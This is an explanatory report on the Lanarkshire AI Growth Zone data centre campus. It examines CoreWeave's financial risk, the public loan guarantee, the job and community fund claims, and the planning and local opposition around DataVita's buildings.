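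Investors became much more worried about CoreWeave in the autumn, after the National Wealth Fund had given its guarantee. Burns (2026), in *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks*, reports that CoreWeave bonds due in 2031 fell to about 79 per cent of their face value in October. A buyer at that price would earn almost 16 per cent a year if CoreWeave paid in full, a return investors demand only when they see a serious chance that it won't. A disappointing stock market debut by a similar company in South Korea set off the latest fall. Microsoft had also just cancelled a data centre deal in the UK.

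These bonds are unsecured, so their holders have no claim on particular assets. In May 2025, S&P Global Ratings assessed an earlier issue and estimated that unsecured bondholders would get back about 25 per cent in a default. DataVita would probably be in a similar position if it claimed unpaid rent, except that it would also get its buildings back.

CoreWeave can still borrow far more cheaply against its customers' contracts. In November it was preparing such a loan at 7 to 7.5 per cent, about half the yield on its riskier bonds. Its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said the parent company would sell no more unsecured debt through 2027 "at current yields". CoreWeave also expected about $9 billion in advance payments and deposits from customers within three months.

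The Lanarkshire rent would not strain CoreWeave, since the £43 million a year in the earlier example would be less than half a per cent of its expected revenue for 2026. Even in financial trouble, CoreWeave would have good reason to keep paying, because it can't earn money from its chips without a building to run them in. The danger to DataVita is that CoreWeave collapses, or restructures and closes its less profitable sites.

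CoreWeave in turn depends on a few very large customers. Microsoft provided roughly 67 per cent of its revenue in 2025, according to the financial newsletter longyield, and is building its own AI data centres. The $132.5 billion of contracts is reassuring for the next few years, but contracts for AI computing usually run for much less than 15 years, and the chips age quickly. CoreWeave will probably have to find new customers and install new chips at DV1 and DV3 at least once before the lease ends.

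### Whether the public should share the risk

Oliver Holbourn, the National Wealth Fund's chief executive, argues that private finance "can be difficult to secure for emerging infrastructure at this scale". Banks judge a loan partly by how similar loans have turned out, and AI data centres have little history. The guarantee lets three large banks lend to one while risking only a fifth of what they lend. If DataVita repays them, they may finance the next building without help, and the fund will have supported the project without spending anything. The share they still risk also gives the banks a reason to check the project properly.

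In May 2026, however, three months before the DataVita deal, CoreWeave (2026) announced a $3.1 billion loan for which investors had offered more money than it needed. CoreWeave wrote of an "emerging asset class", which supports Holbourn's point that this sort of lending is new, but the demand suggests that plenty of investors were prepared to try it. The comparison isn't exact, because CoreWeave's loan was much larger, had a credit rating and relied on contracts with CoreWeave's own customers, whereas DataVita's lenders have to rely on CoreWeave.

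It is also unclear how much the guarantee changed. DataVita was already building when it got the loan. Without the guarantee, DataVita might have stopped, or it might have finished the same buildings with more expensive loans. In the second case, the public support mainly made the project more profitable for its owners.

The strongest objection is that the public carries most of the lenders' risk on capacity that a private company will control. Taxpayers bear 79 per cent of the lenders' losses if the data centres do badly. Any profits go to HFD Group and CoreWeave, and the two public bodies get back their money with interest or a fee if the project does well. The public bodies have not announced any right to use the computers.

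A high enough fee would answer part of this objection. An annual fee of 2 per cent, for example, would earn the fund about £4 million a year on its £202 million. If the fund would lose 40p in the pound on a default, that fee would fairly compensate it for a 5 per cent chance of default each year. Without knowing the actual fee and the fund's own estimate of the risk, outsiders can't tell whether taxpayers got a reasonable price.

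DV4 will be a better test of Holbourn's argument. It would cost nearly three times as much as the August loans and has no announced tenant, so at present DataVita has no rent from it to offer a lender. If DataVita borrowed the full £849.6 million and needed the same share guaranteed as in August, the National Wealth Fund would have to guarantee another £572 million. If banks lend for DV4 without a guarantee, the August guarantee will have achieved the purpose Holbourn gave for it.

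## The jobs and the community fund

### How the 3,400 jobs divide

About three quarters of the 3,400 jobs DataVita has forecast are construction jobs. In its January press release, the UK Government said around 800 would be "high-paying AI jobs", including AI researchers, coders and the permanent staff who run and maintain the data centres. The other 2,600 or so would involve building the data centres, the infrastructure around them and the renewables park.

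The 3,400 jobs promised in the press release include 50 apprenticeships. Glasgow City Region, a partnership of councils, lists these beside the 800 and 2,600 jobs as if they were extra. The government didn't say how long the apprenticeships would last or whether all 50 would run at once.

Peck reports in *DataVita's North Lanarkshire site named AI Growth Zone* that the permanent jobs would be in data centre operations, renewable energy and AI-related fields. Some of the 800 jobs may therefore be for technicians at wind farms that DataVita has not yet applied to build.

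Neither DataVita nor the government has published a breakdown of the 800 jobs. Jobs running the data centres should follow if DataVita builds the campus, but jobs for AI researchers and coders depend on other employers coming to Lanarkshire.

### Jobs, job-years and permanent posts

Suppose 100 people spend two years building a data centre, which then employs 10 technicians for 20 years. Construction provides 100 temporary jobs and the data centre provides 10 permanent ones, but each group does 200 job-years of work, where a job-year is one person's work for one year. A developer could truthfully announce 110 jobs, although 100 of them would end when the building opened.

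Developers often include jobs at other companies in the totals they announce. The Scottish Government's *Substantiated facts of employment statement made by a Member of Parliament* describes the three usual categories, using renewable energy as its example. Direct jobs are at the companies themselves, indirect jobs are in their supply chains, and induced jobs are supported by all these workers spending their wages. If the builder's orders let a cable factory hire 15 people, and the workers' spending lets local shops and cafés hire another 5, the announced total could grow from 110 jobs to 130.

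Developers usually estimate indirect and induced jobs by multiplying the number of direct jobs by a fixed number, called a multiplier. The industry lobby group techUK estimates that each job in data centre operations supports between 1.4 and 2.5 others in the wider economy, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data Centres*. On that estimate, the 10 technicians would account for 24 to 35 jobs, including their own.

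### The figures for single buildings

DataVita and its lenders have given more specific figures for the three buildings at Chapelhall. Those for DV1 and DV3 come from the National Wealth Fund, and Salivio reported those for DV4.

| Project | Construction | Permanent posts |
|---|---|---|
| DV1 expansion and DV3 | About 600 jobs | About 100 |
| DV4 | 2,650 job-years | 120 |
| Whole zone | About 2,600 jobs | About 800, including AI jobs outside the data centres |

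The DV4 figure would mean an average of 1,325 people at work during the two-year build, or one job-year for every £321,000 of the construction budget. At that rate, the £300 million of loans for DV1 and DV3 would pay for about 940 job-years, enough to employ 600 people for just over a year and a half. The two sets of figures are therefore consistent, though one is in jobs and the other in job-years.

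The 2,600 construction jobs announced for the whole zone must be a number of workers, not job-years, because DV4 alone would need more than 2,600 job-years. At DV4's rate of about 22 job-years per MW, building 500 MW of data centres would take around 11,000 job-years. If DataVita did it all in five years, it would need an average of 2,200 workers, and the energy parks could bring the number to 2,600. Over fifteen years, the same work would employ about 740 people at a time. The 2,600 figure is therefore believable only if construction takes about five years, which looks very ambitious because most of the campus's capacity has no building application yet.

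DataVita expects at least 40 per cent of DV4's capital contracts to go to local suppliers, though the reported plans don't define "local". If that share applied to the full £849.6 million, local firms would win about £340 million of work. They wouldn't necessarily spend it locally, because a Lanarkshire contractor might have to buy generators and cooling equipment from abroad.

### Permanent jobs per megawatt

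Of the two new buildings, only DV4 has a reported capacity. It would have 120 permanent jobs for 120 MW, or one per MW. At that ratio, a 500 MW campus would have 500 permanent jobs.

The rate for DV1 and DV3 is less certain, because DataVita has not published DV3's capacity. If DV3 has the 26 MW estimated from its financing, the two projects add about 42 MW and create about 2.4 jobs per MW. The difference from DV4 is plausible, since a building needs a reception, security guards and on-call engineers whatever its size, so doubling its capacity doesn't double its staff.

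For comparison, APRS's *Data centres in the Scottish planning system would double Scotland’s energy demands* (2025) lists Ravenscraig, the rival scheme in the same council area, at 550 MW. Ravenscraig's developer, Apatura, expects 440 jobs on the site, according to the BBC's *Ravenscraig site could become AI data centre in £3bn plan*.

| Basis | Permanent jobs per MW | Jobs at 500 MW |
|---|---|---|
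| Ravenscraig, on-site jobs only | 0.8 | 400 |
| DV4 | 1.0 | 500 |
| DV1 expansion, DV3 and DV4 together | About 1.4 | About 680 |
| DV1 expansion and DV3 | About 2.4 | About 1,190 |

The most reasonable estimate uses DataVita's figures for the buildings it has planned and DV4's rate for the rest. The three buildings would have 220 new permanent posts, and the remaining 314 MW would add 314, for a total of about 530. The data centres would provide 16 per cent of the 3,400 jobs, and roughly 270 of the 800 AI and data centre jobs would have to come from elsewhere.

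National estimates differ much more. Common Weal, a Scottish think tank, gives about 8.3 permanent jobs per MW for data centres today and 1.6 for the new generation. A 500 MW site would have 4,150 jobs at the first rate and 800 at the second. The second number matches DataVita's, but this may be a coincidence, since DataVita's 800 includes AI researchers and coders.

The choice between old and new data centres also explains a dispute over the UK jobs total. The government and the industry often quote techUK's forecast of more than 40,000 new jobs by 2035. The environmental think tank Verdant estimates 10,400 direct jobs, according to the IET's *UK data centre boom could create just a quarter of promised jobs*. Verdant used a database of planned data centres and criticised techUK for extrapolating from older figures.

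The renewable energy trade body REA's *Data Center MythBusters Vol 1* (2026) gives the most favourable example, quoting a report by KAO Data, a data centre operator, that credits the 675 MW cluster at Slough with more than 14,000 jobs. That is about 21 jobs per MW, or over 10,000 for a campus the size of Lanarkshire's. Slough is a poor guide to Chapelhall because it is a cluster of data centres near London that grew over many years, and the total probably includes jobs at suppliers and other businesses. DataVita's own forecast for DV4 is about a twentieth as many jobs per MW as at Slough.

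### Where the 3,400 came from

DataVita supplied the estimate, so the method behind it may be in the zone application, which the Scottish Government has refused to release. When an MP asked in February for a breakdown of each zone's jobs by construction, on-site operations and other categories, the UK government gave only the total for all five zones, more than 15,000. It said it made no specific assumptions about the nature or location of the indirect jobs.

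In March, the UK government said the numbers came from project teams and "should be treated as projections rather than firm forecasts". It had no comprehensive data on how many jobs the zones had created so far. In *CoreWeave*, Narayan (2026) answered a question about the jobs CoreWeave's investment would bring by giving the same total for all the zones.

More is known about how other zones' figures were calculated. For South Wales, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2026) said it based its estimate of more than 5,000 jobs on Cambois, a data centre development in Northumberland. Officials took the 1,200 construction jobs and 400 operational roles expected there, increased them to allow for South Wales's larger capacity, and applied a multiplier of about 1.5 to 1.6. The multiplier alone would raise Cambois's 1,600 jobs to about 2,500, so officials must have roughly doubled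 the number to allow for capacity. They therefore assumed that twice the capacity would create roughly twice the jobs, although larger data centres tend to need fewer staff per MW.

The headline figure for Cambois was 4,000 jobs. The government had attributed it to Northumberland County Council, but Foxglove (2026), working with the Financial Times, traced it through the council to the developer. Lanarkshire's jobs figure also came from the developer, DataVita, but the government acknowledged this from the start.

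APRS, a charity, sent the UK Government a freedom of information request about the Lanarkshire jobs estimate and published an analysis of the reply. According to Scottish Business News, the charity says up to 90 per cent of the 3,400 jobs are either temporary construction work or "ghost jobs" that may not be in Scotland.

Ninety per cent of the 3,400 jobs is 3,060. Construction accounts for 2,600 of those, so APRS must be counting up to 460 of the 800 AI and data centre jobs as "ghost jobs", which would leave only 340 permanent jobs in Scotland. DataVita's figures for its own buildings suggest about 530 at full size, so 90 per cent is probably a little too high. But the government admits it makes no assumption about where indirect jobs will be, which supports APRS's broader complaint.

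### APRS's review of data centres worldwide

In March 2026, APRS also published a review of employment at data centres around the world, using public figures that included audited reports on government funding schemes. Its main finding was that a data centre usually employs 20 to 50 people, according to STV News' *Ministers accused of using ‘hugely inflated’ jobs figures for data centres*. Stop Climate Chaos Scotland's *Hyperscale AI data centres briefing and recommendations* (2026) repeats APRS's range, so it is not independent support.

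DataVita's 120 posts at DV4 would be more than twice the top of APRS's range. The figure could still be realistic, because 120 MW is large for a single building and data centres need staff day and night. Keeping one position filled around the clock takes about five employees, so 120 staff would mean about 24 on duty at any time. APRS's range is given without the size of each data centre, so it doesn't show how many people a building like DV4 needs.

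APRS also looked at Cambois and found that the 4,000 jobs consisted of 1,200 in construction, 2,700 indirect and induced jobs, and 100 at the data centre. That last figure conflicts with the 400 operational roles that DSIT used for its South Wales estimate. On either figure, permanent staff are a small part of the total.

The review's other main example is northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world. APRS found that companies had invested $71 billion in data centres there over the past decade and created three jobs for every $100 million, compared with 168 in manufacturing. The American campaign group Food & Water Watch calculated that data centres across Virginia had created one permanent job for every $13 million invested since 1990, or nearly eight per $100 million.

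DataVita's staffing forecast for DV4 works out to about 11 permanent jobs per $100 million of construction budget, which is more than either figure. But that budget probably excludes the chips, which are the most expensive part of an AI data centre. At the cost per MW that Epoch AI estimated for CoreWeave's site in Chester, Virginia, a fully equipped DV4 would cost about $4.6 billion and create 2.6 jobs per $100 million, close to APRS's figure for Virginia.

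A low number of jobs per pound is a weaker objection when the money is private, because taxpayers couldn't spend the £8.2 billion on factories instead. The comparison with other uses does matter for the public guarantee, the electricity discount and the grid capacity that another employer could use.

A UK Government spokesperson told STV News that the report "fundamentally misrepresents how jobs are counted for major infrastructure projects". The spokesperson said the government had never claimed that thousands of people would work inside a data centre, and that its figures included construction, supply chain and "wider jobs across the economy". This is a fair defence of counting temporary and indirect work, but it doesn't match the January press release, which put every job outside the 800 in construction and left no obvious place for supply chain jobs.

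### The innovation parks and Dell's move

DataVita also expects jobs outside the data centres, at what it calls innovation parks. Danny Quinn said in January that the company was creating the parks and attracting investment from "some of the world's leading technology companies". The parks are meant for "next-generation industries", which could include AI companies that want offices near the campus.

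The parks are DataVita's best answer to the point that data centres employ few people. A software office can employ hundreds of people while using very little power. But a company writing AI software can rent computers from anywhere with a good internet connection, so it has no strong technical reason to be in Airdrie. It might still come for cheap offices, local universities or similar firms nearby. Neither DataVita nor HFD Group appears to have published a jobs forecast for the parks, so it isn't clear how many of the 800 jobs depend on them.

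Dell is the first large company to announce a move. In August, the UK Government said Dell's Scottish team would be based at Mercury House, in the AI Innovation Park, "creating high-skilled jobs". Steve Young, Dell's UK managing director, said only that "our Scottish team" was moving to Lanarkshire. Common Weal's rates for data centre staff don't apply to an office like this. *Dell joins Lanarkshire AI park* (Salvador, 2026) notes that Dell's investment and the number of new jobs were undisclosed.

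The move brings a well-known company to the park, and Dell's staff will presumably spend some of their money nearby. But if they already work elsewhere in Scotland, in Glasgow for example, the move shifts jobs to Lanarkshire without creating new ones for Scotland. Dell hasn't said how many people are moving, when they will arrive or whether it plans to recruit more, so there is no figure yet to add to the 3,400 jobs.

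### What the community fund would pay

The community fund is supposed to provide up to £543 million over 15 years, an average of £36.2 million a year. North Lanarkshire has about 340,000 residents, so that would be a little over £100 per person each year. The government says the fund could support, for example, training for AI jobs, after-school coding clubs, local charities and foodbanks.

The money for the community fund is to come from the development as data centre capacity comes online. Holyrood's *Data centres balancing economic growth and environmental concern* mistakenly described the fund as a UK Government pledge. The government's contribution to the zone is the separate £5 million for local AI projects.

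Dividing £543 million by 500 MW gives about £1.09 million per MW over 15 years, or £72,400 per MW each year. DataVita plans to contribute less per MW for DV4. It has earmarked £75 million over 15 years for a community investment fund linked to the building, which is £5 million a year, or about £41,700 per MW. At that rate, the whole campus would contribute £312.5 million over 15 years, compared with £543 million.

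| Capacity paying into the fund | Yearly payment at the £543 million rate | Yearly payment at DV4's rate |
|---|---|---|
| DV1 expansion and DV3, about 42 MW | £3.0 million | £1.8 million |
| The same with DV4, about 162 MW | £11.7 million | £6.8 million |
| Full campus, 500 MW | £36.2 million | £20.8 million |

DataVita hasn't explained the difference. The energy parks might contribute as well, since wind farms in Scotland usually pay local communities £5,000 per MW a year. On 800 MW of wind, that would come to £60 million over 15 years before inflation, only about a quarter of the gap. The £75 million could also be on top of the £543 million, but it is more likely to be DV4's share.

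The timing could make an even larger difference. If the 15 years started now and the campus grew steadily to 500 MW over the first ten, its capacity would average 333 MW over the whole period. At £72,400 per MW a year, the fund would receive £362 million. To reach £543 million at that rate, payments for each building would have to run for 15 years from its opening, and the last might not arrive until about 2051.

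The sums are also large enough to affect DataVita's profits. In the loan example, DV1 and DV3 would need to bring in about £43 million a year after running costs, or between £650,000 and £1 million per MW, depending on whether DV1's existing capacity is included. A payment of £72,400 per MW would take roughly 7 to 11 per cent of that. DataVita could afford it on those figures, but a company whose costs had risen would have a good reason to pay less if it were free to.

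### Who would run the fund, and whether DataVita has to pay

DataVita and the UK Government don't appear to have published any agreement that binds DataVita to pay the £543 million, although ministers told the UK Parliament in January that the money was "committed". The government also hasn't published the terms of the zone's designation. Those terms might include the fund, in which case failing to pay could put the designation at risk.

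DataVita says an independent board will govern the DV4 fund and support projects that local people propose. It hasn't said who would appoint the board, whether residents would have seats or whether the same board would control the rest of the money. The fund is for all of North Lanarkshire, so how much say the people living beside the campus had over the spending would depend on those details.

There is no sign that the fund has paid anything out. In August, the UK Government said in one sentence that people in Lanarkshire were already feeling the benefits and that the fund was still "in the works". Contributions depend on new capacity, and the first expansion was probably unfinished in early December, so the lack of payments doesn't mean DataVita has broken a promise.

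A Local Benefit Plan under the Treasury's Data Centre Covenant could make the promise firmer. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Data Centre Covenant* that the October Budget included measures to keep communities' support while encouraging developers to build. A plan with the council or residents could fix the rate per MW, the starting date and what would happen if DataVita sold a building. Collins reported at the time that ministers were still considering whether to make such investment compulsory, and the Treasury has not said whether Lanarkshire will need a plan.

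DV4 should also generate more than £30 million in business rates over 25 years, or about £1.2 million a year. Business rates are a tax, separate from the community fund. Scottish ministers take them into account when they share out money between councils, so North Lanarkshire Council's budget would not necessarily grow by the full amount.

HFD Group's separate donation of £1 million a year would total £15 million over the fund's 15 years, less than 3 per cent of the £543 million. The government didn't link the donation to data centre capacity, so HFD could start paying before any new building opened. HFD doesn't appear to have announced which groups will receive the money or when the first payment is due.

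## Land, planning permission and local opposition

### Who decides what

AI Growth Zone status does not give DataVita permission to build anything. Planning is devolved, so every data centre on the campus needs consent under Scottish rules, and North Lanarkshire Council takes most of the decisions. Scottish ministers can "call in" an application and decide it themselves. They normally do this only when an application raises an issue of national importance, according to *Data centres* by Scottish Parliament researchers Rehfisch, Davies, Kerr and colleagues (2026).

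If the council refuses permission, the developer can appeal. A reporter, a planning specialist who works for the Scottish Government, usually decides the appeal. Ministers can also "recall" an appeal, which means they decide it themselves after the reporter makes a recommendation. In August 2026 they recalled the appeal for a proposed data centre at Redheughs Avenue in Edinburgh, according to the Scottish Government's *Data centre planning direction* (2026).

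| Decision | Who takes it |
|---|---|
| AI Growth Zone status | UK government |
| Permission for a data centre | North Lanarkshire Council, unless Scottish ministers call in the application |
| Appeal against a refusal | A reporter, unless Scottish ministers recall the appeal |
| Wind, solar or battery site of more than 50 MW | Scottish ministers, after consulting the council |
| Smaller energy site | North Lanarkshire Council |

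UK ministers cannot take over any of the planning decisions. The UK government plans to treat data centres as nationally significant infrastructure, which would stop councils from deciding on large ones, but CMS notes that the plan applies only in England. Even so, in September Stop Climate Chaos Scotland, a coalition of more than 70 organisations, wrote to the planning minister asking the Scottish Government to confirm that councils keep the decision inside AI Growth Zones (*New developments regarding hyperscale data centres*, 2026).

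### From first notice to detailed approval

A large data centre counts as a major development, and its developer has to go through four steps.

1. **Notice.** The developer sends the council a proposal of application notice, which announces that it will consult the public before applying. It then has to wait at least 12 weeks and hold public events.
2. **Application.** The developer submits its plans, and the council checks that they are complete, which is known as validation. Residents can now object formally. They generally have only 21 days, according to APRS (2025).
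3. **Permission in principle.** The council decides whether a data centre of roughly this size and type is acceptable on the site. It can attach conditions.
4. **Detailed approval.** The developer applies again with the final design, layout and equipment. The council can reject the details, but it can't reopen the question of whether a data centre belongs there.

A developer can combine the last two steps by applying for full permission at the start. Permission in principle costs less to prepare and suits a company with no tenant yet, because the tenant may want changes. Its disadvantage for residents is that the council makes the main decision before anyone has seen the final design. Stop Climate Chaos Scotland says many in-principle applications contain too little detail and wants councils to use their power to ask for more.

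DV4 has reached the second step. HFD Renewables, a company in DataVita's parent group, held consultation events on 12 May and 2, 4 and 24 June, and took comments until 1 July, according to Public Notice Portal's *Chapelhall, Lanarkshire* (2026). The developer summarises these comments in a report to the council, but they do not count as objections, so residents who want to object have to write again once the application is submitted.

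The application was public by 2 September, when CoStar News published *DataVita lodges plans for £849.6 million Scottish data centre* (2026). The council normally has four months to decide a major application, so its deadline would be around the start of January 2027. The council doesn't appear to have decided by early December.

### The second site, at South Langridge Farm

DataVita lodged two notices on 19 January 2026, ten days before the UK government announced the zone. One appears to be for DV4. The other is probably the one described in STV News' *Data centre plans for land near farm*, which covers land at South Langridge Farm, near Newhouse. HFD Renewables proposes a data centre, other buildings, a substation and batteries there, and says the batteries may come under a separate application.

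The countryside charity APRS calls this second building DV6 in its list of proposed data centres. The list gives the zone a capacity of 500 MW over two sites, and DV4 a capacity of 100 to 125 MW. After DV1, DV3 and DV4, about 314 MW of the 500 MW target remains. South Langridge Farm would therefore have to hold most of the campus, because it is the only other site for which DataVita is known to have given notice of a data centre.

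HFD planned consultation events for South Langridge Farm in April and June, but no application seems to have followed. Under Scottish law, a developer must apply within 18 months of its notice or start again. If the notice is one of those from 19 January, HFD has until July 2027 to apply.

### "Green data centres" in national policy

The council has to judge each application against its local development plan and National Planning Framework 4 (NPF4), the Scottish Government's national planning policy. NPF4 includes "green data centres" in National Development 12, its plan for a digital fibre network. This status establishes the need for them, but they still require planning permission. Rehfisch and colleagues explain that objectors to a national development can challenge only details such as its height or noise, not the principle of building it.

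The status is therefore very valuable to a developer, yet NPF4 does not define "green". In October 2025 Ivan McKee, then the planning minister, told the Scottish Parliament that large AI data centres could qualify. He suggested four things for councils to consider:

- how far the data centre uses renewable energy
- whether its technology is energy-efficient
- whether it keeps water use low
- whether it supports the reuse of waste heat

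McKee said only that councils "may wish to consider" these criteria, and he set no minimum for any of them. In June 2026, John Swinney, the First Minister, gave a different definition of a green data centre: one "approved with due account taken of the environmental implications" of the development. This definition is circular, because a council needs to know whether a data centre is green before it decides whether to approve it.

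DataVita says DV4 meets all four criteria, according to Project Scotland's *DataVita submits plans for new data centre at Chapelhall* (2026). Its case is strongest on water and energy efficiency, for which it has set numerical targets. It has designed the building to allow heat recovery but has no customer for the heat yet. It also promises 100 per cent renewable electricity "backed by certificated Scottish generation". Certificates can come from existing wind farms, so DV4 could meet the renewable power criterion without any of the energy parks DataVita announced in January.

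Campaigners reject this approach. Ben Christman, legal director of the Environmental Rights Centre for Scotland, calls "green data centre" a meaningless term that could let harmful projects through. Stop Climate Chaos Scotland argues that NPF4 mentions green data centres only in connection with fibre broadband and that the term should cover only small ones. McKee's answer contradicts that reading, but it was a minister's interpretation and not part of the policy, so a court or planning reporter could disagree with it.

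New national guidance is due to settle the definition. If ministers publish it before the council decides on DV4, the council will have to take it into account, so the test could change after DataVita applied.

### Building on green belt land

A green belt is land around a town that planners keep mostly free of buildings, to stop the town spreading and to preserve open space. Scottish Business News describes a "strong presumption" against most development there. Scotland's national planning framework, NPF4, allows some exceptions, including renewable energy projects and essential infrastructure, but the developer still has to explain why the project needs a green belt site and can't go elsewhere.

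NPF4's green belt policy helps the energy parks more than the data centres, because it names renewable energy as an exception. DataVita would have to argue that a data centre is essential infrastructure, perhaps as part of the country's digital network. It could also argue that new buildings have to be near DV1 to share its power supply and staff. That second argument is reasonable for DV4 but harder to make for a separate site at Newhouse, especially when a rival developer plans a 550 MW data centre on the old Ravenscraig steelworks, which is not green belt farmland.

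DV3 avoided the green belt problem because its site is former industrial land. The Herald reports that the two sites in the January notices are mostly green belt, but doesn't give a figure for each, so it is unclear how much of DV4's site is green belt.

### When a data centre needs an environmental impact assessment

An environmental impact assessment (EIA) describes in one document a project's likely significant effects on wildlife, water, air, climate and people's health. Some projects, such as nuclear power stations, always need one. For many others, the council decides case by case in a "screening opinion".

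Until September 2026, councils decided case by case whether a data centre needed an environmental impact assessment (EIA), and often decided that it didn't. When Action to Protect Rural Scotland (APRS) looked in December 2025, councils had made this decision for five data centres and required an assessment for only one. APRS lists DV4 as "EIA not required".

The rules changed two weeks after news of the DV4 application. Scottish Government's *Direction for new data centres* (2026) announced on 16 September that every new data centre with a power capacity of more than 50 MW must have an EIA. It isn't clear whether this applies to DV4:

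- The planning minister, Hannah Mary Goodlad, told the Scottish Parliament that it covers existing applications too, according to Stop Climate Chaos Scotland. The Labour MP Scott Arthur understood the policy in the same way, as Arthur (2026), in *Progress on Data Centres in Scotland, but more work remains*, makes clear.
- The wording of the direction refers only to new applications, Stop Climate Chaos Scotland says. On 29 September it asked Goodlad to confirm in writing that existing ones are covered.

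Neither Goodlad nor the council appears to have said publicly whether DV4 now needs an EIA. Ministers could settle this by ordering one for DV4 alone. On 17 August they ordered one for a 200 MW data centre on the edge of Edinburgh, after the council there had decided it did not need one.

DataVita has submitted separate reports on noise, air quality, transport, flood risk, ecology, heritage and several other subjects. Data Centre Review says APRS called DV4's environmental impact assessment (EIA) "totally inadequate". APRS's own list has no EIA for DV4, so the charity was probably criticising DataVita's separate reports.

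An EIA would add a single assessment of the combined effects, including those of DV4 together with DV1 and DV3. It might not cover South Langridge Farm or the energy parks, because developers usually have to include only other projects that already exist or have permission. If DataVita had to prepare an EIA now, the work and a new round of consultation would probably take several months.

### 212 hectares or 9,000 acres

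The published figures for the project's land differ enormously. The table converts them to the same units.

| What the figure describes | Hectares | Acres |
|---|---|---|
| DV3's site | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| Two sites that APRS linked to data centre buildings | 113 | 280 |
| The notices of 19 January | 212 | 524 |
| The "site" in DSIT's statement to MPs | 3,640 | 9,000 |

The 212 hectares are the land inside the red lines that developers draw on a map to mark the limits of a proposal. STV News reported a lower figure of 280 acres (about 113 hectares) from APRS's director, Kat Jones. She seems to have been describing the same two sites, so one figure may be wrong or may leave out some of the land.

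Buildings would occupy a small part of the 212 hectares. The Cato data centre proposed in Fife would have 28 hectares of buildings for 600 MW. At the same density, 500 MW would need about 23 hectares of buildings, a ninth of the land in the notices. Roads, a substation, batteries and landscaping would take up some of the rest. The two sites look large enough for the whole 500 MW, but the council would have to approve them.

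The site area in the UK Parliament's record of the ministerial statement is 17 times larger than the area in the notices. It would cover about 8 per cent of North Lanarkshire, equivalent to a square six kilometres on each side. Data centres can't account for that much land, so the figure most likely includes land where DataVita hopes to put wind turbines and solar panels, though that area would hold well under half of the planned wind capacity. The Herald reports an APRS estimate that the energy parks would add "many hundreds of hectares", which is much vaguer than the 100 square kilometres in APRS's own summary.

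No map of the zone's boundary appears to be public. APRS's report refers only to sites "where we believe the AI growth zone is planned", and Jones told The Herald that there was little information about how far the zone extends. Applicants for zone status had to supply a map, so one should exist, but it would be in DataVita's application, which the Scottish Government has withheld. Data Centre Review states that DV4 is entirely within the zone, but without a map the public cannot check this or tell which other land is included.

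The zone's boundary makes little difference to planning, since a green belt field inside it has the same protection as one outside. The boundary matters more for the proposed electricity discount and priority for grid connections, which would go only to data centres in the zone. It also matters to nearby residents who want to know what to expect.

### The NatureScot emails

NatureScot is the public body that advises the Scottish Government and councils on wildlife and landscape. Diane Davidson, of the Woodhall, Faskine and Palacecraig Conservation Group, used a freedom of information request to obtain NatureScot's emails and minutes about the zone.

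Colin MacPhail, an agricultural consultant on NatureScot's board, approached its chair and chief executive on HFD's behalf. In an email on 20 January, he wrote that the developers were "very keen to catch up with you both". He said they expected the government to name the site as Scotland's only AI Growth Zone on 29 January, and called this "highly confidential". The meeting took place on 2 March.

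Davidson objects that developers were discussing their plans with public bodies "while communities were kept in the dark". Jones says it is extremely concerning that a board member of an agency meant to protect nature acted as a "go-between" for the developer of a hyperscale data centre.

HFD replied that any responsible developer would talk to NatureScot early, and that communities would rightly criticise one that didn't. It said NatureScot had made clear at the first meeting that planning applications would go through the normal local process, separately from any wider discussions. HFD also pointed out that it had lodged its notices before the announcement.

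NatureScot said its staff and board members meet developers "on occasion", and described its contact with HFD as a fact-finding and learning exercise. It recommended that HFD discuss nature restoration with North Lanarkshire Council.

HFD is right that early contact with NatureScot is ordinary, and the documents as reported contain no promise of favourable treatment. But HFD's route was unusual, because most developers can't ask a board member to introduce them to the chair and chief executive, and neither can a residents' group. HFD's point about the notices is only a partial answer, because a notice for a data centre would not have told residents that the government was about to make the area an AI Growth Zone with a target of 500 MW.

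HFD said the conversation covered peat restoration, wetlands, tree planting, a wildlife corridor along the M8 motorway and a possible national nature reserve in Lanarkshire. According to HFD, the community fund of up to £543 million would support this work. The UK government had suggested other uses for the fund, mainly training and local charities, so nature projects would have to compete for the money.

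### A later phase in South Lanarkshire

The minutes of the March meeting also mention a possible "future phase" in South Lanarkshire on a "similar basis", with data centres, innovation parks and energy parks. Jones says this shows that DataVita's plans extend beyond Chapelhall.

HFD says that it holds only options to buy or lease land there, and that it has not consulted anyone because it has no active plans. It promises formal notice and full consultation if it makes a proposal.

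The two accounts are compatible. The minutes show that HFD has thought about a second campus in enough detail to list its parts, but an option does not commit it to anything, and developers often hold options they never use. South Lanarkshire Council would decide on any data centres there. Without a boundary map, it is unclear whether they would belong to the existing zone.

### The residents' case

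Local opposition to development began before the zone existed. Davidson's group spent ten years fighting Europark, a plan for homes and other buildings on green belt land at Woodhall, Faskine and Palacecraig. The council and the Scottish Government also opposed the plan, and the group won after the case went to appeal. Ann Glen, a trustee, fears that the data centres will destroy substantial parts of the green belt that the group thought it had saved.

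Davidson calls the project a "greengrab" of farmland and wildlife corridors, and says landowners are under "immense pressure" to sell to developers. Jones says ancient oaks on green belt land have already been felled for an extension of the existing data centre. Residents also doubt that the campus will bring many jobs.

Davidson says the planned data centre would need twice as much energy as the whole of Airdrie. If she means DV4, that is probably an underestimate. At a constant 120 MW, DV4 would use as much electricity in a year as about 420,000 typical homes, and Airdrie has fewer than 40,000 residents.

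The objection with most support in the planning documents is to what Davidson calls the "sliced-up approach". DV1's expansion, DV3, DV4, South Langridge Farm, the batteries and each energy park may all have separate applications, some going to the council and others to ministers. Each could look acceptable by itself, and no authority would have to decide whether the whole project was. Almost every large campus grows one building at a time, so this isn't necessarily a tactic by DataVita. But the UK government announced the development as a single project, with one total for investment and one for jobs, so it is reasonable to ask for a single account of its effects.

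DataVita's managing director, Danny Quinn, agrees with the campaigners about much of the Scottish market, saying that the "vast majority" of proposed data centres will never be built. He argues that DataVita is different because it has run a data centre at Chapelhall for more than ten years. He also says Scotland could turn its clean power into exports of computing, just as it turns barley into whisky, a more valuable product.

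After the consultation, the company changed its plans for DV4 by lowering the building, moving equipment away from homes and adding about 1,000 metres of native hedgerow, at least twice the length it would remove. These changes would make DV4 less intrusive for nearby residents, but they don't address objections to its energy use or to building on green belt land.

### The council's position

North Lanarkshire Council says it is "supportive in principle" of AI Growth Zone status and the economic benefits it could bring, but that it would assess any application on its merits and consult on it as it would on any other.

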